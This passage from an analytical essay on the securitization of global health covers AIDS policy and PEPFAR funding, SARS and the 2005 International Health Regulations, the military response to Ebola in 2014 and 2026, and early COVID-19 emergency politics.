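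Uganda and Thailand had treated AIDS as a danger to the nation well before the Council did, and Feldbaum judged that this helped in both cases. In 1986 Fidel Castro told President Yoweri Museveni that 18 of 60 Ugandan officers sent to Cuba for training had tested positive. Museveni then led a national campaign and spoke openly about the disease. In Thailand, the army's tests of conscripts showed how fast HIV was spreading among young men. From 1991 the government put the prime minister in charge of AIDS policy and promoted condoms in every brothel. Infection among conscripts in the north fell from more than 10 percent in the early 1990s to under 7 percent in 1995. In both countries, infections in the military alerted leaders to the danger, but teachers, health workers and ordinary citizens carried out most of the response. Because these leaders were protecting their own people, they did not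 face the choice between national interest and altruism that troubled Elbe.

China's experience seems to contradict Elbe's worry about civil society. In the 1990s, an unsafe, government-supported trade in blood plasma infected many villagers in Henan province with HIV, and officials denied the problem for years. Lo (2018), in *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, found that the number of Chinese non-governmental organizations working on AIDS rose from 52 before 2003 to more than 600 in 2010, although the state restricted them. Another scholar had attributed this growth to the SARS epidemic and new leaders in Beijing. Lo replied that groups working on tuberculosis or cancer had not gained similar recognition, and argued that the Security Council's framing and the Global Fund's support explained the difference.

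The Fund's money is a simpler explanation for the gains than the Council's words. If Rushton is right that the Fund did not grow out of the security agenda, China is weak evidence for the benefits of securitization. The gains were also fragile. Lo found that the groups lost influence as foreign money declined and they became divided. A 2016 law also required foreign organizations to register with the security police.

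### Dependence on one donor

From about 2007 critics argued that AIDS was receiving too much money. The health economist Roger England said that it caused 3.7 percent of deaths but received 25 percent of international health aid, and that separate AIDS programmes drew staff away from ordinary clinics. Defenders cited a review by Yu and colleagues, which found that the programmes had sometimes diverted resources but had mostly improved primary care. Whiteside and Smith were more worried about dependence on foreign donors, because patients must take AIDS drugs for life. Donors paid for 98 percent of Mozambique's AIDS programmes, and more than three-quarters of that money came from PEPFAR.

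In January 2025 the second Trump administration froze foreign aid, and PEPFAR's work stopped within days. A waiver soon allowed treatment to resume, but many clinics had lost staff, and much of the prevention work did not restart. In July 2025 the Senate removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending reductions, which suggests that the programme still had supporters in both parties.

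That September, in its *America First Global Health Strategy*, the State Department promised to keep paying for drugs and front-line health workers at first, then hand responsibility to the recipient governments through multiyear agreements. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025, and the department planned to start implementing these agreements in April 2026. Bush had presented PEPFAR as mercy, whereas the new strategy justified health aid as a way to make the United States safer, stronger and more prosperous.

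## SARS in 2003 and the new international health rules

The AIDS epidemic was almost twenty years old when the Security Council first discussed it. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, caused worldwide alarm within four months of the first known case, in southern China in November 2002. The outbreak was over by July 2003. *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19* (Zhou, 2024) reports that 26 countries had notified the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, of 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths. AIDS killed about 2 million people in 2003 alone, but it was SARS that led governments to accept binding new rules on reporting outbreaks.

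### China's concealment and WHO's alert

China had most of the cases, with more than 5,300 people infected and 349 dead, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Its government concealed the outbreak for about three months. Hospitals had to report an epidemic through local and provincial offices to the health ministry, and officials at each level risked their careers by passing the news on. The disease was new, so it was not on the list of infections that Chinese law required them to report. The National People's Congress was also due to meet in March 2003, just as new leaders were taking over. Zhou points out that China broke no international rule by staying silent, because none required it to report such a disease.

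WHO first heard of the outbreak in February, from emails and internet rumours. That month an infected doctor from Guangdong province stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 12 March WHO issued a global alert, and three days later it called SARS a worldwide health threat. In April it advised travellers to postpone trips to several places, including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. It did not ask the governments for permission, and no treaty gave it the power to issue such advice.

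Scholars have described these alerts as a securitizing move by an international organization. WHO could not close an airport, so the move depended on others accepting it. Travellers and airlines did, at great cost to the cities named. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew its advice about Toronto within a week. But WHO's member states approved of what it had done, although it had stretched their rules. In May 2003 they used their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, to ask WHO to go on using unofficial reports and to alert the world when necessary.

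China's concealment ended in April. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor, told journalists that one Beijing hospital had 60 SARS patients, although the health minister had admitted to only 12 in the whole city. On 14 April President Hu Jintao declared a "people's war" on the disease. Within a week the government had raised Beijing's official count to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. Chinese leaders also apologized for their failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*. Vice-Premier Wu Yi took over the health ministry, inspectors went out to the provinces, and workers built a 1,000-bed hospital outside Beijing in seven days.

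The campaign also relied on the police and on harsh penalties. In May, China's highest court announced that people who deliberately spread the virus could face execution. Zhou notes that the outbreak was too short to show whether the country could sustain such strict measures, or pay for them. A more lasting change came in 2004, when the government set up an online system through which hospitals could report 37 diseases directly to Beijing, bypassing the provincial offices that had delayed the news of SARS. Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that surveillance had improved by the time COVID-19 appeared, but that officials again covered up the disease at first.

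### How SARS ended a ten-year revision

Countries had agreed on rules about epidemics long before anyone called disease a security issue. From the nineteenth century, governments held 14 International Sanitary Conferences, partly because cholera and plague disrupted trade, as *An Awkward Fit* recounts. WHO adopted its own regulations for six diseases in 1951 and later renamed them the International Health Regulations (IHR). By the 1990s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often broke the rules. Some didn't report cholera outbreaks because they expected other countries to ban their exports.

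The World Health Assembly asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995 (Hardiman 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). WHO first considered asking countries to report groups of symptoms, such as fever with bleeding, without waiting for a diagnosis. It dropped the idea after pilot studies showed that this did not work. In 2001 the Assembly supported the revision in a resolution entitled "Global health security". The term refers to the policy field that treats the cross-border spread of disease as a threat to states, and surveillance and containment as the defence. There was still no agreed text in 2003.

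The delay affected the law more than the practical work. David Heymann, who led WHO's response to SARS, recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that WHO had set up a network of outbreak experts as part of the revision, and that this network proved useful against SARS. WHO could therefore write methods it had already used into the new rules. Negotiations intensified in 2004, and the Assembly adopted the rules on 23 May 2005.

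*Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, which reviewed the ten years after SARS, attributes part of the urgency to the outbreak's effects on travel and business. By then governments also feared avian influenza, which had begun killing people in South-East Asia. In May 2006, a year before the new rules took effect, the Assembly urged governments to apply them voluntarily because of avian influenza.

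### What the 2005 rules require

Suppose a district hospital admits six farm workers with a fever that no one can identify. Under the old regulations, the government would have had no duty to tell anyone abroad. Under the 2005 rules, national officials have 48 hours to assess whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread to other countries, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. They must also notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza.

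This test replaced the fixed list of diseases, which couldn't include a disease that nobody had discovered. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) describes the change as possibly the most important advance in surveillance. British researchers tried a draft of the test on 30 events from the national surveillance bulletin for England and Wales in 2003. It selected 12, including every event that the researchers thought might become an international emergency.

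If the government in the example says nothing, WHO may still hear about the farm workers from a newspaper, a charity or a doctor's post online. The 2005 rules allow WHO to use such reports and ask the government about them, and the government must respond within 24 hours. A government that expects the news to get out also has less to gain by hiding it.

WHO's director-general can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The rules define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The director-general consults a committee of outside experts, but does not need the consent of the country where the outbreak began. The director-general also issues recommendations, for example on screening travellers. WHO declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024, for influenza,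 polio, Zika, COVID-19, and twice each for Ebola and mpox. The polio emergency began in 2014 and was still in force more than ten years later. This fits de Londras's point that emergencies can become permanent, although the measures in this case are mostly vaccination and surveillance.

The fourth addition required each country to build its own capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks at every level from the village to the capital. The deadline was June 2012, with possible extensions to 2016. Without this capacity, the doctor treating the farm workers might have no laboratory to send a sample to.

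### No penalties and no fund

WHO cannot punish a government that fails to report an outbreak, or send investigators into a country without its permission. Its recommendations are only advice. Countries must use measures no more restrictive than necessary, and explain to WHO any extra ones that interfere with trade or travel, but they can ignore these requirements too. In 2009 Mexico quickly shared news of a new influenza, and several countries banned its pork, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that reporting an outbreak honestly would hurt their country's trade.

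The rules also came without a fund. Governments have to pay for their own laboratories and staff, and Baker and Fidler judged the duty to help one another find the money weak at best. They predicted that lack of money would be the hardest obstacle. Only about a fifth of countries told WHO that they had met the 2012 deadline. AIDS had brought in billions of dollars for treatment without leading to comparable rules. After SARS, governments agreed on strong rules, but the countries least able to follow them got little money.

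Richer countries did spend money on themselves. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* lists new public health agencies in Canada and Britain as part of SARS's legacy. This is accurate for Canada, but Britain had announced its agency in 2002, before the disease was known.

### How far the security framing explains the result

WHO was already using the language of security two years before SARS, but that had not been enough to finish the revision, so the outbreak itself seems to have mattered more than the label. WHO also promoted the finished rules as a matter of security. In 2007 its director-general, Margaret Chan, said that when the whole world is at risk, defence "becomes a shared responsibility of all nations". *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) opens with those words. Chan's statement was an example of macrosecuritization, but it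 came two years after the Assembly had adopted the rules.

Several features of SARS made cooperation easier. It spread along air routes within weeks, and it killed nearly one in ten of the people known to have caught it, including doctors and nurses in rich cities. The economists Jong-Wha Lee and Warwick McKibbin estimated that it cost the world economy about $40 billion in 2003, mostly because people stopped travelling and shopping. Governments could see this damage directly, whereas with AIDS they had needed a theory about failing states to see it.

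Health workers could also stop SARS without a vaccine or a drug. Patients passed on the virus mainly after they were visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them, then trace and quarantine their contacts. Baker and Fidler explain that influenza and HIV are harder to control because people often spread them before they have symptoms. So the success against SARS is weak evidence that the same methods would work against another disease.

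States' interests were also unusually well aligned. Every country gains from early warning about an outbreak elsewhere, and sending a report costs far less than closing coal-fired power stations. The country that reports bears a loss, but no government could know whether the next outbreak would start at home or in a neighbouring country. Governments could therefore accept a general duty to report, with some protection against excessive trade bans. Their interests were less aligned on the promises about money and capacity, because poor countries needed the most new equipment and rich countries had no obligation to buy it.

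The security framing helps to explain WHO's conduct in March and April 2003. Treating SARS as an emergency gave WHO a reason to act before governments reported cases and to warn travellers against those governments' wishes, which it could not have done if it had treated the outbreak as routine. Governments then turned this improvised power into law, with a definition of an emergency, an expert committee and limits on travel and trade restrictions. Most of the daily work under the rules, such as testing samples and training staff, fits a risk framing because it continues when there is no emergency.

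### The rules after the American withdrawal

COVID-19 led to another revision. On 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting, the Assembly adopted amendments by consensus after negotiations that had nearly collapsed. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks. They also set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to coordinate funding, which is meant to help poor countries find money but does not oblige anyone to provide it. The amendments took effect in September 2025. Governments adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement that year, but are still negotiating its annex on sharing viruses.

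The United States formally rejected the amendments in July 2025, as Aboulenein reported in *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. The health department said the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns, but WHO's recommendations remain advice under the amended text. A country that rejects amendments would normally stay bound by the earlier version, but the Trump administration has said it will no longer be bound by the regulations at all, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026).

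On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would leave WHO. A year later the government declared the withdrawal complete. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states.

Whether the United States has legally left WHO is in dispute. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but in 1948 Congress reserved a right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. The United States has not paid, so Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that it remains a member. The World Health Assembly has acted on the same view. In May 2026 a committee of member states agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million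 in dues is still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The Assembly also declined to recognize Argentina's withdrawal (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*).

The practical effects are clearer. The United States had supplied 15.6 percent of WHO's revenue in 2022 and 2023, more than any other donor. WHO cut almost 3,000 jobs, or 22 percent of its staff, in the first half of 2025, KFF reports. The American government has sought information about outbreaks through agreements with individual countries, extending the health strategy that began with Kenya. Agreements with 35 countries were due to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Cullinan (2026), in *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation*, reported the day before that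 they were not ready. Even if the agreements work, they would leave out countries that had not signed, where an outbreak can start as easily as anywhere else.

The emergency procedure still works without American participation. In late November 2026, WHO's director-general kept an international emergency in force for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that had caused more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). WHO asked other countries to check travellers who might have been exposed to the virus, without unnecessarily disrupting flights, and called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments against this species of the virus. Violence in the region was also keeping health workers from reaching patients, and reporting rules cannot solve that problem.

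## The 2014 Ebola response, Resolution 2177 and the use of troops

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it, and in many outbreaks it kills about half of those infected. When it spread through West Africa in 2014, WHO took more than four months to declare an international emergency, although the 2005 rules allowed it to do so without the consent of the country where an outbreak began. By the end of September the Security Council had called the epidemic a threat to international peace, and the United States had begun sending soldiers to help contain it. Britain and France also sent troops.

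### The late declaration

The first known patient was a small boy who fell ill in a village in southern Guinea in December 2013. Doctors did not identify the virus until March 2014. It reached Liberia that month and Sierra Leone by May. In June Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which was treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was out of control.

Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared an emergency on 8 August. In *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*, the MSF researchers Calain and Abu Sa'Da (2015) called this a belated recognition of the epidemic's size. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that WHO officials had feared a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. WHO had defied governments over SARS without clear legal power to do so, but its officials were reluctant to defy them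 over Ebola even though it had since gained that power.

The table compares the main decisions with WHO's counts of cases, which are rounded.

| Date | Event | Total cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2014 | WHO publishes news of Guinea's outbreak | 49 |
| 8 August 2014 | WHO declares an international emergency | 1,700 |
| 18 September 2014 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 2177 | 5,300 |
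| Mid-November 2014 | The first treatment unit built by American troops opens | 14,400 |
| 28 January 2015 | The last of these units opens | 22,000 |
| 29 March 2016 | WHO ends the emergency | 28,600 |

The epidemic killed more than 11,300 people. In Liberia, new cases peaked at 635 a week in late September and then fell quickly, according to The New York Times' *Empty Ebola Clinics in Liberia Are Seen as Misstep* (2015). Sierra Leone's peak came about two months later.

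### What the Security Council asked for

On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to the UN Secretary-General to ask for a coordinated international response and for help with the economic damage from restrictions on trade and transport. They asked for this help before the Council acted, whereas in 2000 African officers had called the American position on HIV/AIDS paternalistic.

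The Council met on 18 September, chaired by the American ambassador, Samantha Power. Science's *U.N. Security Council passes historic resolution to confront Ebola* described the meeting as the Council's first emergency meeting on a public health crisis. The vote was unanimous, and the resolution had 134 co-sponsors, the most in the Council's history, according to Scrip's *Ebola*. The co-sponsors included Russia and China, neither of which voted for the 2021 draft on climate change.

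In Resolution 2177, the UN Security Council (2014) determined that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. In Resolution 1308, it had said only that HIV/AIDS might pose a risk. The Council explained that Ebola was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and might lead to unrest. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both emerged from civil wars about a decade earlier, so this fear was more plausible than it had been for Botswana. But the Council's reasoning made the stability of states the main referent object, although people were dying in large numbers whether or not their governments were in danger.

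Although the Council had found a threat to the peace, it did not invoke Chapter VII, and its main requests used the words "calls on" and "urges":

- Governments should lift general travel and border restrictions, and airlines and shipping companies should keep serving the affected countries.
- Governments should send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff.
- They should follow WHO's recommendations under the International Health Regulations.

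The Council's request for open borders is surprising if one expects securitization to bring exceptional restrictions. Christian Enemark, a scholar of international relations, argued in a 2017 article that the Council was trying to secure circulation, meaning to keep people and goods moving while others controlled the virus. His reading fits the paragraphs on travel well but explains less about the request for field hospitals. The two requests were connected, though, because foreign nurses could not reach Monrovia, Liberia's capital, if airlines stopped flying there.

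Many governments ignored the request. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance reported in July 2015 that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Australia and Canada had co-sponsored the resolution, but in October 2014 they restricted visas for people from the affected countries. Ghana, however, let UN flights from Monrovia resume, and Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc kept flying to the region. Keeping a border open was politically riskier than co-sponsoring a resolution, because it could lose a government votes.

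The day after the Council's vote, the General Assembly backed the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the UN's first emergency health mission. It was based in Ghana, outside the affected countries, and aimed to have 70 percent of patients isolated and 70 percent of burials made safe by 1 December. Calain and Abu Sa'Da noted that its mandate and authority were limited, but thought it might become a precedent. UNMEER closed in July 2015. During a later epidemic in eastern Congo, the UN appointed a coordinator instead of creating a similar mission.

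### The soldiers and what they built

On 2 September Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, asked UN member states to send civilian and military teams trained to handle biological hazards. The request was unusual for MSF, which normally keeps its distance from armies so that all sides in a war will trust its doctors. MSF added that governments should not use the soldiers to enforce quarantines or control crowds.

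President Obama announced on 16 September that he would send 3,000 military personnel to the region. Resolution 2177 came two days later, so it cannot have caused this deployment, which was the largest, although the same administration was behind both. According to Hossfeld (2018), Obama justified the deployment partly on security grounds, arguing that stopping Ebola in Africa would keep it from reaching Americans and people elsewhere. He also thought only the American military had the resources and discipline for such a large effort.

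The American troops went to Liberia, where they planned to build a treatment unit in the main town of each of the 15 counties. Staff could isolate and care for patients there. NPR's *Ebola Is Changing Course In Liberia. Will The U.S. Military Adapt?* (2014) explained that the purpose was to keep rural patients from carrying the virus to the capital. The plan grew to 17 units, of which the military finished 11. Soldiers also trained health workers, and military laboratories cut the wait for test results from days to hours.

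Obama had ruled out having Army medics treat patients at the new Ebola treatment units. KALW (2014) reported that in early November WHO was still looking for aid groups to run 14 of them. Major General Gary Volesky, the American commander, said he did not want to speed up construction and then have to guard an empty building. Military Times' *U.S. opens new Ebola treatment unit in Liberia* (2014) dated the first unit's opening to 10 November, while *The New York Times* gave 18 November. One date may be for the ceremony and the other for the first day of work.

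Britain sent about 750 military personnel to Sierra Leone that autumn and built six treatment centres. The first, at Kerry Town, opened on 5 November, a few weeks before the country's cases peaked. Unlike American troops, British military medics treated some patients, in a ward for infected health workers. Britain committed £427 million to the response overall. France sent far fewer soldiers. Its military doctors ran a small centre for infected health workers in Conakry, the capital of Guinea, from January 2015. President Hollande promised €100 million.

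The United States spent the most. The Pentagon's operation cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and in December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola, part of it for American hospitals. By then a patient had died in Dallas and two of his nurses had caught the virus. Calain and Abu Sa'Da thought the realization that the epidemic could easily spread beyond Africa finally brought adequate resources, and the timing of the vote supports their view. In April 2016, only 16 months after the vote, the administration transferred about $500 million of unspent Ebola funds to the fight against Zika.

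### The figure of 28 patients

The American units treated only 28 people with Ebola, according to a widely repeated figure from *The New York Times*. Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* repeated the figure and added that nine of the 11 units never had an Ebola patient. Liberia had more than 10,000 cases in all.

The figure may leave out the Monrovia Medical Unit. The American military built this hospital near the airport for infected health workers, and officers of the US Public Health Service ran it. It treated 42 patients, 18 of whom had Ebola, according to Medical Xpress (2015). If the 28 did not include these 18, the total rises to 46, which is still very small. The hospital was also meant to persuade more doctors and nurses to volunteer by assuring them of good care if they fell ill, and a count of patients does not measure that effect.

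The decision to build the units was more reasonable in September 2014 than it later appeared. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated that without more help Liberia and Sierra Leone might have 1.4 million cases by January, including unreported ones, so it made sense to build beds that might stay empty. Continuing to build is harder to defend, because by early November there were already signs that the epidemic in Liberia was weakening. Four of the units opened between December and late January. Critics told *The New York Times* that the money could have rebuilt Liberia's health system or supported the work of local communities. One unit, in Grand Cape Mount County, had about 30 staff for every patient, according to the Pulitzer Center.

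### What reduced transmission

Cases in Liberia began to fall before the first of these units opened, so something else must explain most of the decline. Safer burials were one cause. Relatives traditionally washed the bodies of the dead, which are highly infectious, until burial teams in protective clothing took over. Tiffany and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the Red Cross burial programme had prevented between 1,411 and 10,452 cases in the three countries. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how many people a typical unsafe burial would have infected.

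People also changed their behaviour without waiting for foreigners. In September 2014 Sharon Abramowitz and colleagues held discussions with 386 community leaders in and around Monrovia. The leaders described plans to watch for sick strangers, isolate patients at home and bring food to quarantined families. In Lofa County, in the north, weekly cases fell from 153 in mid-August to four at the end of October. MSF had run a treatment unit there, while health workers traced contacts and worked with village leaders to win people's cooperation. The decline is good evidence that treatment and community work could succeed together, but it does not show how much each contributed.

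Treatment beds seem to have mattered more in Sierra Leone, where many opened while cases were still rising. Adam Kucharski and colleagues (2015) estimated with a mathematical model that the beds added there from September 2014 had prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015. They estimated that opening the same beds a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500. The model could not fully separate the effect of the beds from that of simultaneous changes in behaviour, so the 57,000 figure may be too high. Even so, the contrast with Liberia suggests that the American units failed mainly because they opened late, and less because soldiers had built them.

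### Coercion and the argument over troops

The worst abuses came from local forces. On 20 August 2014 the Liberian government sealed off West Point, a crowded district of perhaps 75,000 people in Monrovia, after a crowd looted a centre for suspected Ebola patients there. Residents woke to find soldiers and police blocking the way out, and food prices rose sharply. When a crowd tried to break through, security forces opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died of his wounds. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. The quarantine had given people a reason to hide sick relatives from the authorities, and there is little evidence that it slowed the virus.

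*Saving Lives* (Kamradt-Scott, Harman and colleagues, 2015) examined the civil-military response in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Most interviewees regarded foreign troops as a necessary last resort. A few organizations such as MSF had reacted quickly, but most aid groups were unprepared, and some had withdrawn their staff. Interviewees criticized the foreign forces for avoiding risk and for building treatment units slowly. They also reported threats and some violence by domestic forces, although Sierra Leoneans were generally positive about their own army. The study credited Liberia's president and health officials with strong leadership, and found that distrust of government had hindered public health campaigns, particularly in Sierra Leone.

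Boland (2022) conducted 110 interviews with civilians and military personnel about the British mission. Interviewees said that the clear rules and hierarchy of the military-led response centres had reduced conflict between organizations that had to work together. But they also felt that the way decisions were made had kept local institutions from building their own capacity, leaving Sierra Leone less prepared for the next crisis.

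The anthropologist Adia Benton (2017) objected to the deployments on principle. She asked whose security they served, and saw them as part of a longer trend towards military control of humanitarian work. João Nunes (2016) focused more on the neglect that preceded the emergency. He argued that governments neglect the diseases of poor countries until one of them seems to threaten everyone, and that a response designed to manage a crisis leaves the causes of that neglect in place.

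Nunes's argument is compatible with MSF's call for help. Earlier spending on clinics and laboratories might have made soldiers unnecessary, but by September 2014 it was too late for that, and MSF was turning patients away in Monrovia. Floyd's test is whether less harmful alternatives would work as well. The foreign deployments were easier to justify by that test than the quarantine of West Point, because the foreign soldiers mostly built and supplied things and did not police the population.

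### The vaccine, the emergency fund and the attacks in Congo

In 2015 WHO's member states created a contingency fund so that WHO could send people and supplies to an outbreak before donors had answered an appeal. The target was $100 million, much less than the billions that governments spent on Ebola after the epidemic had grown. WHO also combined its outbreak and emergency staff into a single programme.

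The vaccine was a larger gain. Canadian government scientists had developed it about a decade earlier, partly with money for defence against bioterrorism. There was little commercial interest in testing it, and it took a large epidemic for that to happen. In 2015 researchers in Guinea vaccinated the contacts of each new patient, and the contacts of those contacts. Among those vaccinated immediately, no one developed Ebola ten days or more after the injection.

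Health workers gave the vaccine to more than 300,000 people during the next large Ebola epidemic, which killed nearly 2,300 people in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020. The region had been at war for much of the previous two decades. Armed groups and angry residents attacked clinics and health workers hundreds of times, and in April 2019 gunmen killed Richard Mouzoko, a WHO epidemiologist, at a hospital in Butembo. The Security Council had condemned such attacks in Resolution 2439, in October 2018.

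Distrust had causes largely unrelated to the virus. The government postponed the December 2018 presidential vote in two opposition strongholds, citing Ebola. In a survey of 961 adults in the area in September 2018, Patrick Vinck and colleagues found that about a quarter did not believe the outbreak was real. People who trusted the authorities less were less willing to accept a vaccine. Some responders travelled with armed escorts, and police sometimes forced people to comply with health measures. Liu, who had asked for military help in 2014, now warned that this coercion was making residents see health workers as the enemy. Her warning was consistent with her earlier request, because MSF had from the start opposed using soldiers for quarantine and crowd control.

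### The epidemic of 2026

Congo declared its 17th Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, making it the second largest outbreak on record after the West African epidemic. The existing vaccine was of limited help because it was designed for a different species of the virus. The United Nations' *Spotlight on the Ebola Outbreak* (2026) lists no vaccine or specific treatment for the Bundibugyo species.

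In July, young people vandalized a treatment centre at Nyakunde, in Ituri province, and UN peacekeepers set up a mobile base nearby the next day (Global Issues, *After an Ebola centre was attacked, peacekeepers moved in next door*, 2026). The base allowed the local response to continue. Soldiers in Congo have therefore had a different task from those in Liberia, who built clinics in a country at peace. Protection may be necessary where armed groups are active, but it can make doctors look like allies of one side, which is why Calain and Abu Sa'Da warned against militarizing aid.

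Attention and money were slow to arrive. On 27 August, when there were about 500 new cases a week, Secretary-General António Guterres complained of a "virus of indifference". By then donors had funded 48 percent of a $2.13 billion plan, according to Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action* (2026). The United States was the largest donor, and the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026) put its direct assistance at more than $512 million by early August. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that U.S. money had come at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks. But the U.S. government had abolished USAID, its foreign aid agency, and KFF could not yet tell what effect the reorganization would have.

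The United States had reversed its position on travel since 2014. In June 2026, shortly before the football World Cup in North America, the Trump administration urged European governments to restrict travellers from the affected countries. Lee (2026), in *US urges Europe to step up travel measures*, reported hints that the administration might tighten the rules for travel from Europe if they did not. The State Department said its highest priority was keeping Ebola from reaching the United States. Obama had also spoken of protecting Americans, but his administration had asked other countries to keep their borders open, so the same national interest can evidently support either policy.

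Uganda has both faced and imposed travel restrictions. In June WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, criticized other countries' restrictions on Ugandan travel as unnecessary because Uganda was reporting its cases openly (allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026)). Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 cases. In October, after two travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria, the Ugandan government barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through Uganda, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026).

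## COVID-19, vaccine nationalism and the shortfalls of COVAX

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors first identified in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Within four months it had reached nearly every country. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 had mostly threatened poor countries, but COVID-19 did much of its early damage in rich ones, whose governments had the money and authority to act on a large scale. They closed borders, confined people to their homes and paid for vaccines that arrived faster than any before. They were much worse at sharing those vaccines. The main attempt was COVAX, an international scheme launched in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries.

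### War language and emergency powers

By the end of March 2020, many governments had shut their borders and ordered people to stay at home, although WHO, acting under the International Health Regulations, had at first advised against travel restrictions. Leaders often compared the response to a war. Nathan Sears and other scholars wrote about the securitization of COVID-19 that year. In much of the later literature, scholars assumed that talk of war had made the emergency measures possible.

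Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, tested this assumption by starting with the lockdowns and border closures of March 2020 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, then examining how political leaders had justified them.

In Britain, Health Secretary Matt Hancock spoke on 16 March of "a war against an invisible killer" as he outlined a bill that would let officials detain people, ban gatherings and close airports. A week later Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a lockdown and told people that each of them was "directly enlisted". But much of the public wanted emergency measures before leaders proposed them, which reversed the theory's usual sequence. Some 200 scientists had already demanded stricter measures, and in a poll the day before Hancock's speech only 44 percent of people thought the government was handling the outbreak well. Even during the lockdown,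 51 percent said the government was not being firm enough.

Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, also invoked the Second World War, but he spoke more about protecting vulnerable people from a risk and insisted that schools stay open. The share of Australians who thought the government was overreacting fell from 33 to 18 percent by the end of March. Kirk and McDonald could not tell how much his speeches contributed, because people were also becoming more worried about the virus.

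New Zealand acted earliest relative to the size of its outbreak. It closed its borders to non-residents when it had 28 active cases, and announced a national lockdown at 102 cases and no deaths. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern spoke of managing a "risk" and asked people to be kind. She did not use the word "threat" in either of her main lockdown speeches, and Kirk and McDonald describe the case as exceptionalism without securitization. That description depends partly on which words count as securitizing. Ardern also warned that tens of thousands of New Zealanders would die if the virus spread unchecked, which is a claim about survival even though it names no enemy. The case is good evidence that a government can take emergency measures without talk of war, but weaker evidence that it can do so without alarming people.

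*The Publicness of Pandemic Security and the Shortcomings of Governmentality* lists Johnson, Donald Trump, Hungary's Viktor Orbán and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro among the leaders who at first avoided treating the pandemic as a security issue. Baele found that American speeches on the pandemic centred on war and British ones on saving lives. Hungary's parliament voted on 30 March to let Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew the power in June, but made it easier for the government to declare a similar emergency later. The British parliament gave most of its emergency powers a two-year limit and required a review every six months. An expiry date in the law makes it much easier to enforce Floyd's rule that leaders must end an emergency once the danger has passed.

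### One hundred days at the Security Council

On 23 March 2020 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that people in war zones could get help against the virus. The Security Council took 100 days to endorse his appeal. By then WHO had counted more than 10 million cases and 500,000 deaths, according to the United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call*.

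Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) traces the delay mainly to a quarrel between the United States and China. They first disagreed over what to call the virus. The United States wanted the text to link it explicitly to China. China and South Africa had also questioned whether the pandemic was a matter of international peace and security. France eventually got both powers to accept the name "COVID-19".

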